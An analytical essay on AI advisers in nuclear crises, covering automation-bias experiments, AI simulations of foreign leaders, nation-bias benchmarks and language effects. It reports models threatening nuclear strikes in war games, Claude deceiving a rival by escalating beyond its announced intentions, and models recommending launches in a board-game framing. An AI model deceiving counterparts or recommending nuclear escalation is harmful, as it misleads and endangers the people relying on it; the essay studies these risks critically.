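A student's survey experiment studied automation bias in imaginary nuclear crises. It drew on a September 1983 incident in which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. The 113 participants read five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had under two minutes per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two groups also received what they believed was an AI's assessment.

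After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI was reliable in all four for one group and made one glaring mistake for another. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The table shows how many participants ordered the strike.

| Participants' experience of the AI | Ordered a nuclear strike in the last crisis |
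|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

Giving the AI's warning some weight was reasonable after four good forecasts. Ordering a strike is much harder to defend, because even if the AI's estimate was right, there was a one in three chance that North Korea would not have launched.

After seeing the AI fail once, people apparently stopped following it blindly, which suggests that showing officials a failure could be an easy way to train them. But the last crisis tested only a doubtful warning, so it couldn't show whether the same people would also have dismissed a sound one. Replacing blind trust with a habit of ignoring every warning would not make officials any safer.

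The experiment has other serious limits. The groups were so small that about eight people account for the difference between having the reliable AI and having no AI. About 68% of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the results can't show whether people deferred to the advice because it came from an AI or would have followed any adviser with a good record.

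Chiang and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which groups relied too much on AI more often than individuals did. They suggest that some members started from the AI's recommendation, while others went along with the group or wanted to avoid friction. This gives some support to the fear raised at the Carnegie workshop that a whole group might adopt the AI's view. If several AI systems advised the same group, the pressure to agree might be greater, but *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that most experiments have involved only one.

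### From volunteers to senior officials

The finding that groups fail to share what their members know is the most likely to carry over to governments. Other researchers have repeated this result, first reported by Stasser and Titus, several times. Officials also have more reasons than the volunteers to withhold information, including secrecy rules and rivalry between agencies. The advantage of real disagreement over a devil's advocate probably carries over too, since studies found it among managers as well as students.

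An AI's objections would probably have less effect on senior officials than on volunteers. A minister may have defended a policy in public for years, whereas nobody in these experiments had staked a reputation on an imaginary job candidate. Officials also risk more by contradicting a superior, since a president can end an adviser's career. Lee's seniors could only withhold a small bonus from a junior, and their groups still usually followed them, although three people who agree might have prevailed over one even without any power to reward.

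It is harder to say whether officials would defer to AI more or less than volunteers do. Officials know more about the subject, have staff who can question a recommendation, and would presumably think harder about a real nuclear strike than about a survey question. But fear and lack of time make careful thought more difficult. In the student experiment, four good forecasts were enough to win participants' trust, and an official might have used a system successfully for years. Those participants could also read all 25 indicators themselves, whereas officials could not read all the evidence if an AI drew on thousands of reports.

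The experiments seem to conflict, since Lee's seniors dismissed the AI and Holbrook's volunteers deferred to it. The two groups may have responded differently because they faced different kinds of question. The volunteers were alone and unsure about a matter of fact, and the robot offered an answer. The seniors already agreed on what they wanted, and the AI offered only doubts. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment described here varied both conditions. If it is right, leaders would be most likely to accept an AI's estimate of an adversary's plans when they had no firm view of their own, which is also when they would be least able to spot its mistakes. They would be most likely to dismiss its objections after agreeing on a policy, when they most needed a challenge.

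## Whether AI can represent an adversary's point of view

Leaders would probably be most willing to accept an AI's account of an adversary when they had no firm view of their own, so it matters whether that account is good. An AI playing a foreign leader might be good at imitating the leader's vocabulary and grievances, explaining the leader's past actions, or predicting what the leader will do next. Skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at another. For example, the mock Kremlin that Kent ridiculed sounded Soviet but didn't make decisions as Soviet leaders did.

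### How staff build a simulated leader

Staff usually start with a general language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about any well-known leader. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that this text gives a distorted picture of nuclear decisions. States exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on others believing their threats. Officials question those threats in private meetings, which seldom leave a public record. A model may therefore learn the image that a leader presents to enemies, and it may also reflect Western views of other states.

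Staff write a description of the adversary's role for the AI to play. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and military representatives, in an imagined crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) explains that the designers gave each Russian institution a numerical weight, with the largest for Putin's regime, and added a penalty for escalation based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. They left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Each of these choices was a judgment about how Russia works, and the model had to play within those judgments.

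Staff can then add documents about the leader, either by pasting them into the instructions or by using retrieval, in which software searches a collection and gives the model the passages that seem relevant to each question. Either way, someone has to choose the documents. The prompt in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) supplies background reading, profiles of five countries and a list of past incidents. One model then makes decisions for all five governments, choosing from a fixed list of options. Real governments can't see into one another's deliberations like this, and they aren't limited to a fixed list.

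*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system that lets players attempt whatever they like. Someone must then decide what each move achieves, and designers can give that job to a model too. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the model's language then determines both what the adversary attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin thinks no such game should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

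Some developers also train the model further on specialised material. The Heritage Foundation (2026) trained one on data from a tabletop exercise about nuclear escalation and built its own theory of escalation into the set-up, intending the simulations to test and substantiate that theory. The simulations are poor evidence for it, though, because a model trained on the exercise and given the theory is likely to produce results that fit both.

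The hardest part of having an AI play an adversary may be deciding what the adversary wants. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. When the models set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell what usually makes AI players escalate.

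If the adversary's goal does matter this much, staff need to know it before they can build the simulation, yet it is often what they hoped to learn from it. The same is true of the adversary's appetite for risk. Kent's board would have simulated a cautious Khrushchev. Also simulating a reckless one would have shown what each assumption implied, but not which was right.

### The CIA's virtual leaders

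The CIA already has a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to a New York Times report reprinted as The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The agency developed it over about two years to help analysts with the profiles they write to predict leaders' behaviour. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put the tool into use. The report gives no figures on how often the virtual leaders are right.

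The agency has published more about Snow Globe, which belongs to In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment fund that the CIA helped to found. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes modelling some characters on historical foreign leaders, using public information from sites such as Wikipedia. These characters could significantly change the course of a game. This shows that the descriptions had an effect, but not that they were accurate, because an inaccurate portrayal could change a game just as much.

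Two of the team's problems suggest that giving a model a distinct character can be hard. Before a trial game, they surveyed the players and built each one a personalised AI assistant, but the assistants behaved surprisingly alike. The small model they used in that trial also tended to recommend diplomatic negotiation even when this didn't suit its assigned character, though larger models did better.

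In April 2025 the team ran a full game with six people and a larger model, GPT-4o. Players chose assistants with set dispositions, such as a "pacifist" or an "aggressor", and this time the assistants behaved differently from one another. Three quarters of those who answered a survey (probably three of four people, since three quarters of six is not a whole number) said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. All respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but the countries in the scenario had fictional names, so players often had no facts to check. Only the player with the most AI experience asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

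Brennan and colleagues regard hallucination, a model's tendency to make up plausible falsehoods, as useful in war games, because the model has to invent events that fit the story. The same tendency is a hazard when an analyst asks a model playing a president about a real crisis.

### What experts accept as realistic

In the Svalbard game, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged ChatGPT's performance playing Russia and recognised its style. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic oil exports and staged video footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés disagreed about whether to keep pressing or hold back, a division that a real Russian government might have wanted.

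The specialists found this Russia too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, contacted another head of state privately or lashed out after a humiliation. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation, which encouraged caution, and partly to the lack of a description of Putin's personal style. Some players also felt that Russia kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. This would be a serious fault in an AI adviser, because staff can't use a simulation to compare two moves if the adversary responds to both the same way.

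One episode shows how hard it is to judge realism. The simulated Russia declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a maritime convention. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zone. Wolfe counts the invented legal claim as a success because it forced the allies to debate how to answer it, but counts the faulty citation as an error. A real Russian government might make a false legal claim deliberately, so observers could not tell whether the model was imitating Russian deceit or had got the law wrong.

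Expert approval is also a risky test of an AI meant to correct experts. If Kent's board had reviewed a simulated Khrushchev who secretly sent missiles to Cuba, it would probably have judged him unrealistic. Wolfe suggests building the specialists' criticisms into the next version, including Russia's sensitivity to humiliation and the leader's taste for brinkmanship. This would probably make the AI more convincing, but if it then lashed out after a humiliation, its behaviour would add no evidence beyond the specialists' own opinion that Russia does this.

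### Characters who decide alike

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared real and simulated players in a war game about an imagined crisis near Taiwan. First, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president. Three OpenAI models then played the same game. For each game, one model received descriptions of six players, wrote out their discussion and chose the team's actions.

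The models and the human teams often chose the same actions. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as people did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newer models were therefore no closer to the experts, although "about as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant.

Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference in the results even when they described the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The players' discussions contained little real argument and had a "farcical harmony", as the researchers put it. If a tool produces similar choices for pacifists and sociopaths, it is unlikely to capture the difference between two foreign leaders.

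This seems to conflict with the CIA's April game, in which GPT-4o gave the pacifist and the aggressor distinct voices. But in that game, each assistant had direct instructions about what kind of action to prefer, and the team observed how it talked. Lamparth and colleagues measured what whole teams decided, and one model wrote every part. Models may therefore be better at talking like a character than at deciding like one. Newer models might close this gap, and running each character separately might also help.

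### Payne's nuclear tournament

The most detailed evidence on prediction comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the King's College London study in which models threatened nuclear strikes in almost every game. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

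On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its rival, forecast the rival's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at once. Because the models recorded their forecasts before moving, Payne could compare each forecast with the rival's actual move.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with limited nuclear use at 450. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The table shows how accurate the forecasts were.

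| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much, while Claude showed almost no overall bias. Payne considers the models generally accurate, but the scale makes them look more accurate than they are. All the conventional steps, from a diplomatic protest to total mobilisation, fall between 3 and 100 points, so a model that expected comprehensive sanctions (30) would be within 50 points even if the rival launched a full-scale assault (80). It would also help to compare the models with a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last move.

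The worst mistakes came under deadlines. In one game, Claude was close to outright victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude inferred that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration (a test or a remote explosion), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won. In another game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to launch a conventional offensive on what proved to be the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes.

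Kent's board had made a similar mistake about Khrushchev. A forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right, but will miss the rare departure that causes a crisis. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed when a deadline meant that restraint would lose the game. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, but won six of its eight games with deadlines.

These failures also show that a model can describe a danger without predicting it. Claude had written that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back. In a third game, Gemini wrote that its rival's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only another threat. An analyst who found either explanation shrewd might have trusted the forecast that came with it.

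Payne gives average errors for the open-ended games and for the whole tournament, so these figures can't show how much worse the forecasts became under deadlines. The game included random accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. A critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to counting these accidents in the totals for what the models did. Accidents turned both of GPT-5.2's most extreme choices into all-out nuclear war, and no forecaster could have foreseen them. But in the examples above, the forecasts were also far below what GPT-5.2 had deliberately chosen.

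### Deception mistaken for incompetence

When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once it escalated beyond all-out conventional war, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception, in which Claude built trust and then exploited it. GPT-5.2 noticed the mismatch but put it down to "poor self-calibration", concluding that Claude either didn't realise how its moves would look or couldn't control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 later lost the game decisively.

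GPT-5.2 usually matched its actions to its words, and it described a rival whose actions didn't match its words as a failed version of itself. Payne calls this projection. It is a form of mirror-imaging, so a model can make this error even though it has no nationality or career.

This is only one example, though, and GPT-5.2's explanation was more reasonable than it looks. Under the accident rule, a rival sometimes did lose control of its escalation, and the other side couldn't distinguish this from a deliberate move. GPT-5.2's mistake was not considering deceit as another possible explanation. In another game it described Claude much more accurately, as a rival that would jump up the escalation scale "when it suits them". Payne found projection only occasionally. Staff could reduce the danger by requiring a model to consider deception whenever a rival's words and actions differ.

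### From predicting models to predicting people

Payne's models were predicting the behavior of other models. Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. People might be harder to predict, since leaders get tired and frightened and have domestic enemies. They might also be easier to predict in some ways, because a real leader may have decades of decisions on record, while each model had only a few turns of its opponent's play to work from.

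The two fictional leaders loosely resembled Kennedy and Khrushchev. President Alpha was a young, Harvard-educated leader who worried about looking weak, and Premier Beta was an unpredictable party boss of humble origins. Payne answers the objection that these profiles steered the results by pointing out that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. This supports the study's findings about the models, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a leader, because it suggests that changing the model could alter the behaviour more than changing the leader would.

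Kennedy gave up the American missiles in Turkey, but no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or withdrawal. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of moves. The rules help explain this, since the side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory.

Some of the models' apparent insight also came from the briefing. Payne praises GPT-5.2 for describing Gemini as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. But the intelligence briefing on Premier Beta had already described him in nearly the same words. A CIA analyst using a virtual president could make the same mistake, crediting the model with an insight that a colleague had written into the profile.

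Testing a simulated leader on past crises has a similar problem. A model asked to play Khrushchev in September 1962 has been trained on accounts of the missiles, so it can explain his decision even if it could not have predicted it. Snow Globe can draw on a database of 496 historical crises, which is useful for designing games, but the outcomes of many of them may be in a model's training data. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses the same database to compare the behaviour of eight models with that of governments in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. This kind of comparison can show whether models escalate about as often as governments do, but a model that matches that rate could still be wrong about which government will escalate, and when.

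A fair test needs real decisions that the model has not read about. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) comes closer, because it compares simulated politicians with real votes. The models leaned towards the centre-left, both when predicting votes and when holding to a politician's position against counterarguments. Giving them more information about a politician helped. Having them reason in writing before answering also helped, particularly with smaller models. But members of parliament vote often, publicly and largely along party lines, so a model can get many votes right just by knowing the party. A leader in a nuclear crisis has no party line to follow. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would capture how strange people can be.

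The CIA could run a better test than outside researchers can. Before a foreign leader decides on a troop deployment or a ceasefire, the agency could record forecasts from the virtual leader and its own analysts, along with a baseline forecast that the leader will carry on as before. After a few hundred decisions, it would know whether the simulation added anything to the other two. It would learn most from decisions in which a leader broke with habit, because those resemble September 1962, but they would be far fewer.

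## Whether AI models carry a Western picture of other states

A simulated foreign leader may behave unrealistically because the model learned about that leader mostly from outsiders. Kent's board studied Khrushchev closely and still assumed he would reason like an American, and critics expect models trained largely on Western text to make the same mistake. Researchers have found that models treat countries differently, but the differences don't consistently favour the West, and many of the tests can't show whether a model has misjudged anyone.

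### How one-sided text shapes a model

Developers collect more web text in English than in any other language, and foreign journalists, academics and officials wrote much of the collected text about Russia, China and North Korea. Models also learn from translated speeches and state media, but these show how a government wants others to see it.

Every nuclear state keeps its deliberations secret, but some eventually release more than others. Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, and historians have published transcripts. Nothing comparable is available for North Korea's leaders. A model can therefore learn how American officials argue in private, but it has to learn about North Korean leaders mostly from their public threats and what foreigners say about them. It may fill the gaps with patterns from governments that have left fuller records, which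 would be a form of mirror-imaging.

Developers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, which can add the values of the raters and of whoever instructs them. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models before and after this later training to try to separate its effect from that of the text. The models read about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles so that a consistent preference for one country could not come from the facts of the incident.

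Before the later training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, all three Western models were less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models were more favourable. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed the most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so it could favour a country without any facts about it.

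Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, and the fourth Chinese model moved slightly against China. Qwen's preference shrank to about 2 to 1 when it had to explain its reasoning before answering. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the later training may have exposed preferences that were already there, since a multiple-choice question may not reveal them in a model before that training. Governments would also use much larger models than these. But if the finding holds for larger models, balancing the training text would not be enough to produce a balanced adviser.

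### Does strategic culture predict behaviour?

Even a model with perfectly balanced sources would need some way to predict a leader's next decision from the country's history. One possibility is strategic culture, a state's distinctive, historically formed beliefs about force, threat and honour. The political scientist Jack Snyder introduced the term in a 1977 study for RAND, in which he questioned whether Soviet leaders would fight a limited nuclear war by the rules American theorists had in mind. Supporters of the idea think such beliefs affect which options leaders consider and which losses they find intolerable.

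Critics object that the idea of strategic culture can become circular. If analysts infer a state's culture from its past behaviour, they can't then use the culture to explain that behaviour. Alastair Iain Johnston, a specialist on China, tried to avoid this problem by looking for strategic culture in classic Chinese texts and comparing it with the decisions of the Ming dynasty. The texts included a Confucian preference for avoiding force, but Ming officials mostly acted on harsher assumptions and were more willing to attack when they were strong. The strategist Colin Gray replied that culture includes behaviour, so it can't be treated as a separate cause. If Gray is right, culture may help analysts understand a state but not forecast its decisions.

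Johnston's finding suggests that a language model trained on what a country's writers say about force may learn their ideals but miss the assumptions that officials act on. Accurate knowledge of a country's past behavior can also mislead, as it misled Kent's board about the missiles in Cuba.

### Nuclear advice for nine countries

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give different nuclear advice to different states. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concerned how far to escalate in a crisis, and the rest dealt with arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers could change which country was making the decision while leaving the rest of the scenario unchanged. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every version five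 times, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers.

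Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The exception was Claude, which chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea. Averaged across all the models, the rate was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The average rates don't divide neatly between Western and non-Western states, since France's was close to Russia's and China's was slightly below Britain's.

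Jensen and colleagues caution that these differences are not evidence of bias, because some may be strategically appropriate. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. In a small sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned that pledge. Identical advice to both countries would overlook a real difference between them. Calling the gap between North Korea and the United States a bias would require knowing how large it should be, and the benchmark has no correct answers or human experts' answers for comparison.

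The models were also recommending what a state should do, which may differ from what it would do. Their advice to North Korea could reflect its real military position or the public threats it makes to deter its enemies. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

A single answer would be an especially poor guide to Pyongyang, because it might reflect chance. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

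*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same research group, found a different pattern outside nuclear policy. It gave seven models 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An American team using one of them to play China might meet an opponent that was too mild, which is not what critics of Western bias usually fear. But this benchmark also has no correct answers to compare the models' recommendations with.

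### Checking models against real votes

The United Nations records how states vote, which gives something closer to a right answer to check models against. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, had models vote as each of the five permanent members of the Security Council on 66 resolutions that failed between 2013 and 2024. The table compares how often each country voted against these resolutions with how often each model did so on its behalf, averaged over three runs.

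| Country | Real votes against | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Britain | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 32 | 63 | 29 | 19 | 13 |
| China | 12 | 46 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4o mini fits the critics' description well. It had Russia oppose almost every resolution and China oppose nearly four times as many as the real China did, while Western states opposed hardly any. The other three models had Russia and China vote against too few resolutions, although Mistral had Russia mostly abstain and seldom vote in favour. All four models underestimated how often Western states vote against resolutions.

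The results also depended on the question. When the researchers asked directly which permanent members were irresponsible, the models often named the United States, although they had portrayed it as too cooperative in the votes. A model that criticises a government may still overestimate how cooperative that government will be.

A follow-up, *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026), again found that models made the three Western members too supportive, while the results for China and Russia varied by model. The researchers also took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked which country was most likely responsible. Three of the four models named Russia most often, and GPT-4o mini named the United States. The researchers count every such answer as a sign of bias because nobody had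 vetoed these resolutions. That seems too strict. Russia voted against more of the 66 failed resolutions than any other permanent member, so a careful analyst told only that someone had cast a veto might name Russia every time.

All the models in the table are well behind those available in late 2026. In the 2025 study, two models that reasoned at length before answering generally did better. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 69 out of 100 for matching Russia's individual votes, compared with 41 for GPT-4o mini. Some of these scores may reflect memorization, since the votes were public and could have been in the training text. Security Council votes are also routine public acts, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model could predict what a leader would risk in a nuclear crisis.

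### Do models share their makers' outlook?

Officials may be able to predict the direction of a model's errors only partly from the country that built it. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how models described prominent political figures in the six official languages of the UN. Their moral judgments differed between models from different regions, and also when the same model answered in different languages. But the Chinese models also differed from one another, and some had a more international focus while others had a more domestic one.

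Other tests found no such link. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, asked four models to vote on 5,555 UN General Assembly resolutions using their own judgment of the text, not as representatives of any country. On resolutions since 2001, the American models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closest to Russia among the five permanent members of the Security Council. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was closest to France. All four were furthest from the United States.

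These results don't mean that American models reflect Russian views. The study included only resolutions that the General Assembly had passed, and GPT-5 supported 97% of them. The United States votes against many resolutions whose stated aims are appealing. In 2020, for instance, it voted against one on the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to 2 and which all four models supported. A model that responds to the wording will often disagree with a government that objects to the legal or financial consequences. This may also help explain the Security Council results, because a model that supports a reasonable-sounding text may predict that Western governments will support it too.

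*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 12 American and 12 Chinese models refused to help people gain power or take it from others. Both groups were slightly more willing to help someone take power from the United States or its allies than from China or its allies. The researchers found no sign that the direction of the bias depended on where the developer was based. The differences in refusal rates were at most 1.7 percentage points.

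Neither study tested whether a model portrays other states accurately. A model could vote like Russia on every resolution about food or disarmament and still be wrong about what Russia would do if it were losing a war. Officials who want to know how a model will portray an adversary therefore have to test that directly, because they can't infer it from the developer's nationality or from which countries the model seems to favor.

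### The same question in Japanese

The nuclear benchmark used only English prompts, but models may draw on different parts of their training in other languages. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise Alpha, a fictional nuclear state competing for a resource with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. The models read about nine rounds of rising tension and chose Alpha's move in the last round, when a nuclear launch would guarantee victory and Beta could not retaliate. The prompt described Alpha's leaders as expecting to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics.

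Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs when Alpha was winning easily, but never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, the rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing badly, using Japanese made little difference to Sonnet's launch rate, although it lowered the rate for another Claude model. Gemini Pro launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones when Alpha was winning.

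Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered more, using Claude Sonnet and the scenario in which Alpha was winning. The table shows how often the model launched under each combination.

| | Instructed to reason in English | Instructed to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language the model reasoned in made a much larger difference. A poor translation can't explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because the two English prompts were otherwise identical. But just telling the model to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, so a small change in the instructions could matter as much as a change of language.

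In Japanese, Claude often wrote about moral duty and the loss of millions of lives, though the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima. Touchent suggests that Claude learned to write this way from Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which has many everyday words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombings. This is plausible but untested, because Touchent could not inspect the training text.

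The other five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, launched in most runs whatever the language. Using a language other than English didn't always reduce launches. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run, nearly twice its English rate.

The setting was also very artificial. Touchent presented it as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. No real leader could be certain that a nuclear strike would bring victory without any harmful consequences. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that using Japanese would make an AI adviser safer in a real crisis. It also did not ask any model to portray Japan or another real country. But it does suggest that two analysts could ask the same model about the same crisis in different languages and get different advice, without either noticing.

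### Would local sources or a local model help?

An obvious remedy is to give the model more material in the adversary's own language, including untranslated military journals, local reporting and domestic arguments. This would also bring in more propaganda, and the material would lack whatever censors had removed. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study published in *Nature*, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

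The language of a prompt may have the greatest effect on the subjects that matter most in a crisis. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) examined how American and Chinese models wrote about 60 political issues in English and Chinese. Prompt language mattered more than the model's origin on issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, while origin was the better predictor on American governance and foreign policy. An analyst who switched to Chinese to ask about Taiwan might therefore get a very different answer, but not necessarily one closer to what Chinese leaders think.

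Censored text is still useful if analysts treat it as evidence of what a government wants its people to believe. A leader who has told the public for years that an island belongs to their country may find it hard to back down in a dispute over it. Staff could ask the model for separate accounts based on official statements, independent local writing and foreign analysis. If the accounts disagreed, staff would at least know that the answer depended on which sources the model used.

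The Security Council study tested a remedy of this kind. The researchers gave models each country's past votes on similar resolutions and its representatives' speeches explaining them, and had the models practise on those votes first. GPT-4o mini's score for matching Russia's votes rose from 41 to 59, and for China's from 28 to 44. But Llama's score for Russia fell from 72 to 54, and Mistral and Qwen got worse overall. Choi and colleagues suspect that the longer prompts confused some of the models. Newer models handle long documents better, so the remedy might work more reliably now, but staff would have to check that it helped with the model and country they cared about.

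Another possible remedy is to use a model from the adversary's own country, and the same study gives this some support. Among the four simpler models, Qwen matched China's votes best, the French model Mistral matched France's best, and GPT-4o mini matched the United States' best. But Qwen predicted that China would oppose only one resolution, when it opposed 12. And DeepSeek-R1 predicted both American and Chinese votes better than OpenAI's reasoning model did, which suggests that it was simply better at the task.

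Chinese AI models aren't built to represent how Chinese leaders think. Their developers don't have the leadership's private deliberations to train them on, and build them mainly to serve customers. Chinese regulations also require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A model can satisfy both customers and regulators without accurately predicting what Xi Jinping would risk over Taiwan.

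## Whether AI would surface neglected evidence or confirm what leaders want to hear

An AI adviser that can't imitate a foreign leader well might still help by pointing out reports that the staff have discounted. Israel had such reports before Egypt and Syria attacked it on 6 October 1973. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* argues that Israeli intelligence had enough indicators to give a warning. It failed to do so largely because of the belief, later known as "the concept", that Arab states would not start a war they could not win.

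### What Israel had in hand in 1973

An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, put most of the blame on military intelligence, which was then Israel's only source of intelligence analysis. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), the commission found that analysts clung to the assumption that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft that could destroy Israel's air force and Scud missiles to deter Israeli strikes deep inside Egypt. Egypt disguised its build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise, and this assumption gave analysts a reason to believe that it was one.

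The analysts were right that Egypt could not defeat Israel, but President Anwar Sadat did not need to. As Brookings explains, he expected the superpowers to step in and force negotiations if Egypt held some territory for a few days. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) argues that a warning requires more than a "golden piece of evidence". It blames Israel's generals and politicians, as well as its intelligence officers, for missing the change in Sadat's thinking.

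A search tool could have gathered the scattered indicators and shown how many did not fit well with an exercise. It could not have settled what they meant, since an army preparing to attack looks much like one rehearsing an attack. A language model might have raised the possibility of a limited war if someone had asked what Egypt could gain from a war it would lose. According to Brookings, a meeting with outsiders, held only to question basic assumptions, would probably have led the Israelis to look harder at what Egypt counted as victory. A model could act as one of those outsiders, though the right question is easier to see in hindsight.

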